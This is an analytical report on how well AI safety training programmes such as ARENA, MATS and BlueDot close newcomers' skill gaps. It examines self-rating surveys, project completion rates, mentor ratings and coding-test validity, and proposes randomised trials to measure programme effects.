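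A lottery for fellowship places would give much better evidence. Programmes that reject 97% of applicants must have many near the borderline, and choosing among them is already partly luck. Several fellowships could together identify 200 borderline applicants and draw lots for 100 places. Before the draw, all 200 would make a change to an unfamiliar codebase, explain the case for AI risk without AI help, and narrow a vague idea to a two-week project. All 200 would take similar tests a year later.

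Suppose fellows and rejected applicants both average 40 out of 100 on the case for risk at the start, and a year later the fellows score 43 and the rejected applicants 42. The fellowships apparently taught very little about it, and the fellows' scores were already low before they were admitted. If the fellows score 75 on the coding task and the rejected applicants 65, the fellowships probably did improve their engineering. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 5.5 points. Some rejected applicants would join other fellowships, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

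Testing the effect of incentives would require a second random draw among the fellows. Half would hear that extension funding depends on their results, and the rest that it depends on how well they chose their question, including whether they dropped a bad one in time. Judges who didn't know the fellows' groups would then rate the questions. Each question would need several judges, because the researchers in Baig's study agreed so little before they talked to each other.

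## Before-and-after surveys: what training programmes change

Most of the evidence on what training changes comes from participants rating their own skills at the start and end of a programme. ARENA has published detailed figures of this kind for four cohorts between April 2025 and June 2026.

### How ARENA teaches

A day at ARENA starts with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over Slack when they get stuck. In summer 2026, the programme had an optional week on the basics of neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves). In the last week, participants did a project of their own between careers talks.

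ARENA doesn't describe its course in terms of the gaps that mentors complain about, but most parts of it match at least one.

| Part of the course | What participants do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Building models from scratch | Write a small language model and game-playing agents | Weak research engineering |
| Replicating papers | Reproduce well-known interpretability results | Few experiments |
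| Pair programming | Write every exercise in front of a partner | Holding back unfinished work |
| Threat modelling | Work out which danger an evaluation should detect | Unfamiliarity with the case for risk |
| Final project | Choose and finish a small piece of research | Poor choice and scoping of projects |

One of the agents that participants build is a DQN, which learns to play simple games by estimating how much reward each move will bring. After each move, the program adjusts its estimate towards a target:

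target = r + γ × (best estimate for the next position)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the game has ended, there is no next position, so the target should be r alone. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate for whatever comes next in the data is 5. The correct target is 1, but a program that doesn't check whether the game has ended uses 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. As with the filler tokens in the happiness vector, this mistake doesn't crash the program, and the agent may even learn something.

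The exercises are less useful as practice for other parts of the job. They have known answers, so participants don't have to judge whether a question is worth asking, and each pair works only on its own small codebase. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including on baselines and statistical significance. Several wanted a longer final project.

### Ratings from four cohorts

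Participants rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives the average rating before and after the course, from ARENA's reports on cohorts 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0.

| Cohort | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 |
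| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 3.7 → 6.3 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

The reports contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which affects the overall findings. The summary for 8.0 gives the final interpretability score as 6.4, and one part of the report on 6.0 gives starting scores of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.9, which are the previous cohort's and were probably left in by mistake.

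Ratings of PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to build neural networks, rose from 4.3 to 7.0 in cohort 8.0.

The gains are similar in every cohort, between 2.4 and 3.6 points, although cohort 7.0 had seven software engineers and cohort 8.0 had only one. The teaching may work equally well for different kinds of people, or people may rate themselves about three points higher after any hard course they enjoyed.

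Participants in ARENA 8.0 also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their estimates total 9.6 weeks for four weeks of taught material: 2.6 for the basics, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. If these estimates are right, the programme more than doubles the speed of learning overall but saves only a couple of days on evaluations.

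These are guesses by people who hadn't tried studying alone. One participant thought ARENA hadn't taught the material much faster than they could have learned it alone, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it by themselves. Both may be right about themselves, since someone who could learn just as fast alone would still learn little if they gave up in the second week of a ten-week plan.

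### Why the ratings may mislead

ARENA surveyed only its own participants, so nobody knows how much similar people improved over the same five weeks without the programme. Many rejected applicants had presumably just practised for a coding test, and the exercises are free online. If participants would have gone from 3.7 to 5.0 in interpretability by studying at home, for example, ARENA would account for only half of the 2.6-point gain in cohort 8.0.

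The meaning of a rating can also change during the course. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning consists of ten ideas, and knows five of them, might rate themselves 5 out of 10. Five weeks later they know 20 ideas but have discovered that there are at least 40, so they rate themselves 5 again. The survey shows no change even though they know four times as much. Some participants in 6.0 raised this problem and thought their ratings understated what they had learned.

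Questions about specific tasks should be less affected by this, because building a DQN means roughly the same thing before and after. In 8.0, confidence in that task rose by 4.6 points (3.3 to 7.9), compared with 3.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole, which fits the idea that people's view of the whole subject had expanded. But they had also just built a DQN with a partner and a teaching assistant nearby, so some of that confidence may fade when they first try it alone. For building a very small language model, 16 of the 26 gave themselves 10 out of 10, so the scores don't separate the good from the excellent.

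To deal with this, ARENA began asking participants in 7.0 how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right, and errors like those would mostly cancel out in an average. In 8.0, far more people thought they had rated themselves too low than too high, which suggests that the true starting point was higher and the gain smaller than the table shows. This is the opposite of the correction the 6.0 participants had in mind. If seven people had rated themselves two points too low and two people two points too high, the average gain would shrink by about 0.4 points.

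A better question would ask participants to rate their starting point again, as a number, so that they made both ratings with the same understanding of the subject. Their answers would still depend on memory, and people who have spent five weeks on a programme may want to see progress.

ARENA treats the ratings with some caution. Cohort 8.0 initially rated itself a full point lower in reinforcement learning than cohort 7.0 had, although it came from a larger pool of applicants and had more people with doctorates. ARENA thinks this cohort was no weaker, and that doctoral students from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that a one-point gain during a course could reflect greater confidence rather than greater skill.

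Selection limits how far the results apply to other newcomers. ARENA chose the 8.0 participants from about 570 applicants, partly by a coding test and interviews. Eight of the 26 who finished had come from AI safety work or another fellowship, and ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme. Somebody who can't yet program comfortably might gain much less from the same five weeks, or fall behind on the second day. Even in this group, some people reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material.

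### Jobs and who stays in the field

Most participants with job offers in ARENA 5.0 and 8.0 didn't get them through the course, though it may have made them better at the work. At the end of 8.0, six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Most of the eight people with offers in 5.0 also had them beforehand, and came largely because the course would help them do those jobs.

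A few openings did come from the programme. Two people in 8.0 and one in 7.0 were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA or in its shared office. In 6.0, one participant found a part-time role and at least two others had started applications as a result. ARENA ran all of these surveys on the last day of the course, so they don't cover anything that happened later.

Many people don't answer later surveys. In early to mid-2024, MATS heard back from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46%. Suppose 80% of respondents to a survey with that response rate still work on AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 91%, if all of them do. People who have left the field are probably less likely to reply, so the true share would tend to be below 80%, but the survey can't show by how much.

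A more recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies from MATS alumni. According to an unsigned MATS analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. The job figures in the analysis are also not much use. Its cohort table shows 83% to 100% of respondents working for AI safety organisations, but the summary underneath gives the share as 50% to 80% or more. The analysis also counts all 18 respondents from the most recent group as working at a leading AI company, which is hard to believe so soon after a fellowship.

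The same analysis is more informative about what alumni thought had helped them. They mentioned improved research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skill was the most common single answer, although the summary says otherwise. But the three answers about getting noticed add up to 75 mentions. A fellowship can evidently help someone's career a great deal without closing any gap in their skills.

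### MATS and research judgement

MATS tries to help its fellows develop what it calls depth (technical ability and knowledge of a speciality), breadth (knowledge of the wider field, including how to review its literature) and taste. In winter 2023–24, the average fellow reported improving by 1.53 points out of 10 on technical depth, 1.93 on breadth, 1.35 on research taste and 1.25 on constructing a theory of change, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

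These gains are about half the size of ARENA's, but that doesn't show that MATS teaches less effectively. Fellows had probably started closer to the top of the scale, and research taste improves slowly because feedback on it arrives slowly. The order of the four gains is also only weak evidence of which skills improved most. If individual answers varied by about 2 points, the average for some 60 fellows would be uncertain by about half a point either way. The difference between 1.35 and 1.25 would then be meaningless, though the larger difference between breadth and theory of change might be real.

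Rocket and colleagues also asked fellows what they would have done that winter without MATS, which is the closest any of these surveys comes to a comparison group. Of the fellows, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. Up to 37% would therefore have been learning to do alignment research anyway, so some of their 1.35-point gain in taste would probably have happened without the programme.

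Besides collecting self-ratings, MATS had former fellows grade each research plan, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. But each fellow wrote only one plan, so the grades measure the fellows' level at that point rather than their improvement. MATS kept grading plans in later cohorts, as its *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* describes. It could measure progress by having fellows also write a short plan in the first week, then giving both versions to graders who don't know which came first.

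By the end of the winter programme, fellows saw fewer obstacles to an alignment career overall, and were less concerned about a lack of mentors and collaborators in particular. But they worried more about funding, and more than 60% named their publication record as an obstacle, so no course can supply everything newcomers lack.

### BlueDot and finished projects

BlueDot has also counted how many participants finish a project, which is a more concrete measure. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 50% of participants submitted one, up from 36% on the March 2024 course and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the June submissions as high quality, compared with 42% in March. Multiplying the two rates shows that 28% of all June participants submitted a high-quality project, nearly double the 15% in March.

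BlueDot Impact had changed the project phase. Participants stayed in their study groups, set weekly goals and had to give one another feedback. They also got templates for the proposal and write-up, and examples of good past projects. These changes seem well suited to people who don't know how to start or who lose focus after starting. But BlueDot made them all at once, so nobody can say which ones mattered. The June course also had a different group of participants, and it was the first for which BlueDot formally hired judges, who may have been more generous than the earlier ones.

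BlueDot's staff thought most participants' research taste had improved only from "poor" to "okay", and credited the proposal template for much of that. Participants could usually recall the main alignment techniques but often failed to grasp the possible impact of catastrophic risks. Some wanted more help with research engineering. A person could therefore finish the course and a project and still have three of the gaps that employers and mentors describe.

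BlueDot Impact has since separated the project from the course. Its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* involves 25 hours of project work, with a weekly meeting of about eight people and an expert. Participants should already be able to code, because the mentors help scope and refine ideas but don't teach programming.

One project that BlueDot Impact (2026) singled out from the January sprint shows good scoping, because it changed one thing about a known method and would have given a clear answer whatever the result. Ivan Wiryadi took published probes that detect high-stakes conversations, translated the test data into Indonesian, and ran the probes without retraining them. On one model, the average score on unfamiliar test sets fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

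In its recent material, BlueDot celebrates projects like this one but doesn't say how many participants finish. A completion rate for the sprint would also be hard to compare with the 50% from 2024, because people now choose to take part. If 40% of a course's graduates joined a sprint and 80% of those finished, the completion rate would look much better than in 2024, even though only 32% of the graduates had finished a project.

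By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 small grants worth over $50,000 in total, mostly for computing power and access to models. BlueDot says that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, which is about 3% to 9% if "100s" means 300 to 900 people. Many of the 10,000 took courses on subjects other than alignment, such as governance, and some of those now working in the field would have entered it without a course.

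BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises participants to leave all of their coding to AI, because 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. It recommends that they spend the time on research taste, which needs many rounds of experiments.

This makes sense for a sprint, and an experienced engineer would lose little. It is riskier for a beginner, given how little Shen and Tamkin's participants learned when they had AI write everything. The post recommends checking the code by asking the same model to summarise it, then questioning the model until satisfied. But if the code doesn't handle the end of a game, the model's summary may well describe what the code was supposed to do, and a beginner who has never built a DQN wouldn't know to ask about the missing step.

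BlueDot Impact has also tried to teach the case for risk more directly. Its *Context Week* describes a four-day residential experiment with 24 people in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. The participants read primary sources on what AI can do and how it could go wrong, and debated positions the organisers assigned them. Arguing for a view one doesn't hold is a good way to find out whether one understands it. The organisers could easily add a test, for instance by asking each person to write a one-page explanation of instrumental convergence and the best objection to it on the first day and again on the last.

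### Which gaps get attention

The table compares what the three programmes work on with what they have published about the results. It leaves out mentors' ratings of MATS fellows because those ratings describe fellows at the end of the programme, not how they changed during it.

| Gap | Where a programme works on it | Published measure of change |
|---|---|---|
| Few experiments | ARENA's exercises, BlueDot's projects | Share of people who finish a project (BlueDot, 2024) |
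| Weak research engineering: small programs | ARENA | Self-ratings |
| Weak research engineering: large shared codebases | Nowhere | None |
| Poor choice and scoping of projects | MATS, BlueDot's sprint | Self-ratings of taste (MATS), staff impressions (BlueDot) |
| Little independence | MATS, to some extent | None |
| Holding back unfinished work | ARENA's pairs, BlueDot's weekly meetings | None |
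| Unfamiliarity with the case for risk | BlueDot's courses, MATS's research plans | Self-ratings of theory of change (MATS) |
| Outdated beliefs about AI systems | ARENA's revisions to its exercises | None |
| Rediscovery | MATS, as part of breadth | Self-ratings of breadth as a whole |

Only ARENA measures engineering before and after its programme, and it measures participants' confidence rather than their skill. BlueDot's completion rate is the only figure based on what participants did.

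Programmes still work seriously on some of the gaps they don't measure. ARENA often rewrites its exercises because techniques can go out of date within months, and for 8.0 it added material on probes and on AI control (using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted). However, it doesn't test whether participants leave with accurate beliefs about current models. People who have shown a partner their half-finished code every day for a month may also find it easier to show a mentor a rough draft, but nobody has followed them into a fellowship to check.

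Working with large codebases is the clearest gap that the programmes don't address, even though MATS itself recommends giving newcomers access to production code. The programmes also pay little attention to management or research with human participants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, training in the field seems strongly oriented towards producing researchers.

### A trial at the admission line

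The lottery for fellowship places would show whether a place helps, but not whether the benefit came from the teaching or from having several weeks free to study. The difference matters because free time is much cheaper to provide. ARENA could separate the two effects, since anyone can use its exercises.

In each cohort, ARENA would admit its 15 or so strongest applicants as usual. It would then randomly divide the next 45, who are close to the admission line, into three equal groups.

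| Group | What they get | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Course | A place at ARENA | Against self-study: the value of teaching, partners and the office |
| Paid self-study | The same exercises at home, a stipend for five weeks and one short call a week | Against usual plans: the value of time, money and a deadline |
| Usual plans | Nothing at first, then a guaranteed place after a year | The starting point for both comparisons |

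Everyone would take the same tests before the draw, six weeks after the course starts and a year later. Three of the tests, on unfamiliar code, the case for risk and scoping, would come from the fellowship lottery. Participants would also look for silent errors in a short training script without AI, then in a different script with an AI agent. Graders wouldn't know which group anyone was in.

A test of research judgement partly exists already. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort received a score for evaluating an imaginary research direction. A before-and-after trial would need several versions of the test, of similar difficulty, so that people couldn't improve just by remembering the first one.

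Suppose the average scores for finding errors after six weeks are 75 for the course, 72 for self-study and 60 for usual plans. Most of the course's benefit would then have come from time and money, and ARENA could probably help more people by paying them to study at home. If the scores are instead 75, 62 and 60, the teaching and the company of other participants were worth the expense. The participant who valued ARENA mainly for its structure would presumably expect the first result.

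One cohort, with 15 people in each group, is far too small. Four cohorts would give 60 per group. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could then produce a difference of about 7 points between the two groups, and the trial would detect a true difference of 10 points nearly four times in five. If people's scores on the tests before the draw have a correlation of 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for them would reduce the 7 points to about 5.

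Some people won't do what the draw assigned them. Eight of the 35 people ARENA selected for 8.0 couldn't come, and some people without a place would find another programme. ARENA should still compare the groups as drawn, because the people who drop out may differ from those who stay. If 80% of the course group attend and 20% of the usual-plans group take an equivalent course elsewhere, a true effect of 10 points will be measured as 6.

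MATS would need a different design, because its mentors choose their own fellows. Comparing applicants just above and below a score cutoff, instead of running a lottery, would reveal nothing about the fellowship's effect. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and a scoring system sent roughly the top 600 on to mentors, according to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026). But applicants near the bottom of the 600 almost never made it onto a mentor's list, so people on either side of the cutoff were nearly certain to be rejected.

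The cutoff that matters is the one on each mentor's list. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. A mentor who couldn't decide between two applicants for the last place could let MATS choose by coin toss. If 40 mentors agreed to this in each of three cohorts a year, there would be 120 pairs. Both people in a pair would have applied to the same mentor, so differences between mentors would affect the comparison less.

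In the three cohorts checked, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Mentors who believe they can tell which of the two applicants is better may be right, but these results give that belief little support. A mentor with a strong preference could stay out of the draw.

The results of either trial would apply mainly to applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants might learn the material anyway, and those far below the cutoff might need a slower course first.

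## Mentor ratings: whether the gaps can be measured separately

Employers told MATS that they want mentors to score each fellow on several skills separately. MATS already collects scores like this for its own use. If the scores distinguish a fellow who codes well but knows little about AI risk from one with the opposite problem, they can be used to find newcomers' gaps with little extra work. If they mostly reflect how impressed the mentor was, four scores add little to a single overall score.

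### Fifty-six fellows in winter 2023–24

Halfway through that winter's programme, mentors rated 56 fellows on the same four qualities that fellows rated in themselves. Rocket and colleagues report averages of 7.4 out of 10 for technical depth, 7.2 for research taste, 7.0 for theory of change and 6.9 for breadth.

These scores are high. On the fellows' version of the scale, a taste score of 5 meant noticing when one is stuck without necessarily finding a better direction, and an 8 meant usually finding and pursuing good directions alone. If mentors used the same definitions, they thought the average fellow was close to independent, which is hard to reconcile with what employers say. Mentors had some reason to be generous because their endorsement helped decide who could continue into the next phase.

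More concrete questions separated the fellows better. Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 could probably write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a research organisation.

The four averages differ by only half a point, but individual fellows could still have had gaps. Suppose one fellow scores 9 for depth and 5 for taste, and another scores 5 and 9. Both averages are 7. They are also 7 if one fellow scores 9 on both and the other scores 5 on both. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the same people score high on everything.

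### One factor or two

An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, dated 10 May 2026, examines whether mentor ratings can measure the gaps separately. It is hosted at a generic address instead of on MATS's website, and MATS has apparently made no public statement about it, but its numbers of fellows and mentors match those on MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did some of the work. Its written summaries disagree with its own tables in several places, and the tables are probably more reliable.

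Mentors rated participants on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to reducing AI risk). The cohorts run from 6.0 in summer 2024 to 9.0 in early 2026. The averages below come from *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), and the last two columns come from *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026). Both are parts of the same analysis.

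| Cohort | Fellows | Average rating | Averaged 8 or higher | Variance explained by first factor | By second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | 21% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | 23% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | 22% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | 21% |

The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the four ratings that varies most between fellows, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first of these sums, or factors, would explain about 25% of the variance if the four ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. Here it explains 60–69%, and all four ratings contribute to it almost equally. A fellow who scores well on one quality therefore tends to score well on the rest.

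MATS concludes that mentors are mainly rating a single overall quality. It warns against reading much into the second factor, which it says explains about 10–15% of the variance, but the table in its analysis shows 21–23% in every cohort. That is too much to ignore, because if the ratings had only one thing in common, the three remaining factors in cohort 8.0 would each explain about 11%, rather than 22%, 7% and 5%.

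The ratings would produce almost exactly this pattern if they fell into two pairs. Suppose domain skill and research execution correlate at 0.76, safety knowledge and mission alignment also correlate at 0.76, and ratings from different pairs correlate at 0.44. The four factors would then explain 66%, 22%, 6% and 6% of the variance.

The tables don't show which ratings belong together, so this division into technical ability and engagement with safety is a guess. Coding-test scores give it some support. In cohort 8.0, they correlated at −0.12 and −0.08 with the two technical ratings, but at −0.33 with each of the safety ratings. Mentors may therefore be able to distinguish technical ability from knowledge of the risk, which is the distinction that matters for machine learning experts who have never encountered the argument. They apparently distinguish much less between domain skill and research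 execution. The form also has no separate scores for engineering, independence or research taste, so it can't show whether fellows lack one of these more than another.

Many fellows can also have uneven skills even when the first factor is large. When two ratings have a correlation of 0.44, the difference between a fellow's two scores varies slightly more than either score. If each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about a third of fellows would have scores at least 1.6 points apart. Some of those differences would come from real gaps and others from careless scoring.

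### Halo, ability or a strict mentor

One explanation for the first factor is the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every rating. A fellow who explains their results clearly in meetings might get an 8 for safety knowledge from a mentor who has never discussed AI risk with them. Another explanation is that the qualities really are correlated, perhaps because a fast learner picks up both coding and the ability to follow an argument.

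Differences in how mentors use the scale could produce the same pattern without either of these. If a strict mentor gives 6s for everything and a lenient one gives 8s, the four ratings will rise and fall together across the cohort, whatever the fellows are like. One mentor from summer 2023 gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving anyone a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might use 7 to mean "fine". With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, most mentors rate too few people to correct for these differences.

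It also makes trends hard to interpret. In the online argument about whether fellows still understand the risk, MATS's leadership listed mentors' ratings among the measures that had consistently risen. The table shows a small rise overall, with a dip in 8.0. But the mentors also changed, and newer ones may care more about execution than strategy.

Research on ordinary jobs suggests that halo is only part of the explanation. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies and still found a general factor after controlling for halo and three other kinds of measurement error. However, Viswesvaran and Ones write in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that researchers don't agree on what the factor means or where it comes from. Supervisors in those studies had also often known their staff for longer than the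 few weeks a MATS mentor gets.

The best way to separate the explanations is to have two mentors rate the same fellows. Suppose one mentor's scores for engineering and safety knowledge have a correlation of 0.5, but the correlation falls to 0.2 when different mentors give the two scores. Then 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from the fellows, and the other 0.3 comes from having the same person give both scores, whether through halo or strictness.

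Even the 0.2 is too low an estimate of how closely the abilities are related, because mentors disagree about each ability separately. If two mentors' scores for the same ability have a correlation of 0.6, the estimate for the abilities themselves is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. (Two mentors who had heard the same praise could still share a halo.)

MATS already has some of the data for this. At least a few fellows had more than one evaluation, but the analysis averaged these instead of comparing them.

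Reviewers separately graded each fellow's research plan. MATS reports that in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, these grades had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with the mentors' average ratings. If mentors were detecting a strong general ability, the correlations should have been higher. But the grades didn't predict publications either, so they may be mostly noise, and these findings don't settle whether the gaps can be measured separately.

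*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that, among 86 fellows in cohort 9.0, those with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Those with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. Fellows from the safety community may have known more about the subject, but a mentor may also expect more of someone recommended by a trusted colleague, so the halo effect could begin before the fellow arrives. The differences are small, and the analysis compared seven types of referee, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance.

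MATS could test for a halo effect more convincingly by giving a random half of its fellows a short course on the case for AI risk, without telling mentors who took it. If mentors then rated those fellows higher for coding as well as safety knowledge, the higher coding ratings would probably be due to the halo effect.

### Why coding scores didn't predict ratings

Three of the cohorts took the same coding test, made by the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) compares applicants' scores with admission decisions and mentor ratings.

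| Cohort | Chance that a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one | Correlation with mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 78% | 0.02 |

The scores were clearly related to admission, since a test unrelated to it would give 50% in the first column. They had no clear relationship with the ratings, although with only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, chance could move these correlations by about 0.25 in either direction. In its analysis, MATS calls the result robust and considers it significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

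Engineering may still matter. Mentors rated only people who got in, and a test usually predicts less well within a group already selected for high scores, an effect called range restriction. If a programme admitted only people with perfect scores, the test couldn't predict which of them mentors would rate higher, because they would all have the same score.

When a programme selects on the test alone, the size of the effect is:

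r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants and r′ is the correlation among those admitted. The ratio u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among applicants. With r = 0.4 and u = 0.4:

r′ = 0.16 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.0256) ≈ 0.17

So a test that was moderately useful for choosing between applicants would look almost useless among fellows, and a cohort of 70 would be too small to reliably distinguish 0.17 from zero.

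The analysis doesn't report u, but a u of 0.4 is probably too low for these cohorts. If scores followed a bell curve, the admission figures in the table would imply a u of around 0.9, and a correlation of 0.4 would shrink only to about 0.37. Scores can bunch at the maximum, though, which could make u smaller. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, 40% of those accepted had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. Even so, range restriction on the test alone may not explain all of the missing correlation.

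Selection on other qualities could also hide the effect of coding skill on mentors' ratings. Suppose performance depends equally on coding and judgement, each scored out of 10, and a programme admits people whose scores add up to 14. One fellow has 9 for coding and 5 for judgement, and another has 5 and 9. They do equally well, so their mentors' ratings don't vary with their coding scores. Yet better coding would improve either fellow's work, and an applicant with 5 for both would have struggled.

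This could also explain why good coders in cohort 8.0 got lower ratings for safety knowledge. A weak coder needed some other strength to get in, and knowing a lot about AI risk is an obvious one. Coding skill and safety knowledge could therefore be negatively related among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a first-hand account by someone who seems to have got in this way. They scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, which looked close to the bottom of the scores other people had posted online. OpenAI's safety team took them anyway, and they thought their essay was the main reason they got an interview. Eight of the nine groups they applied to turned them down.

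Mentors can also miss coding problems or care about other things. The test measured general programming, and a fellow can pass it without ever having trained a model. One mentor who had accepted people with lower scores in winter 2023–24 turned down an applicant with a perfect score. In a later survey, the same mentor said they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

One comparison doesn't rely on mentors. For the summer 2026 cohort, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.15 between the coding test and the task results of the 87 people who finished, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.36. It warns of "severe range restriction" here, since everyone who took the task had already passed several stages, but it gives no such warning for its conclusions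 about mentors' ratings, though fellows had passed even more stages.

Other programmes have faced the same puzzle. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues report that the information American emergency medicine programmes use to choose trainees correlates only weakly with how the trainees perform. A Yale student group found that application scores didn't predict how its fellows did. In the discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, an organiser notes that the group interviewed 37 people in autumn 2018 and admitted about 15, but admitted most applicants in spring. Range restriction should be much weaker in the spring groups, so comparing the two seasons would help show how much it matters.

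For admissions, the relevant correlation is the one among applicants. MATS could estimate it by admitting a few people at random from across the range of scores, although mentors might object to spending three months on the experiment. MATS still tests applicants, and says that those who reach the empirical work test for the winter 2027 cohort take a coding assessment of three to five hours.

### What applications reveal

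Other parts of an application predict mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test does. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) combines test scores, education and counts of relevant experience. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. Together these explain 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings for cohort 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0.

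According to the text, application features explain less than 25% of the variance, but two of the three figures in its table are above 25%. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* (2026), a summary page, repeats the claim beside the same figures. It also gives smaller samples for two of the cohorts, 37 and 58 fellows instead of 57 and 67.

The claim may still be about right, because a calculation with many features and few people always explains some of the variance by chance. There seem to be nine features for cohort 8.0. On average, nine random features would explain about 14% of the variance among 67 fellows and about 17% among the 55 in cohort 9.0. The usual correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 0, 0.23 and 0.12.

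Unreliable mentor ratings would also limit how much an application could predict. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of the fellow's ability could explain only about half of the variance in one mentor's ratings. An application that explained 23% would then explain nearly half of the predictable variance. If the correlation were 0.9, the same 23% would mean applications miss most of what makes a good fellow. MATS could find out which is closer by asking a second person who knows each fellow's work to fill in the same form.
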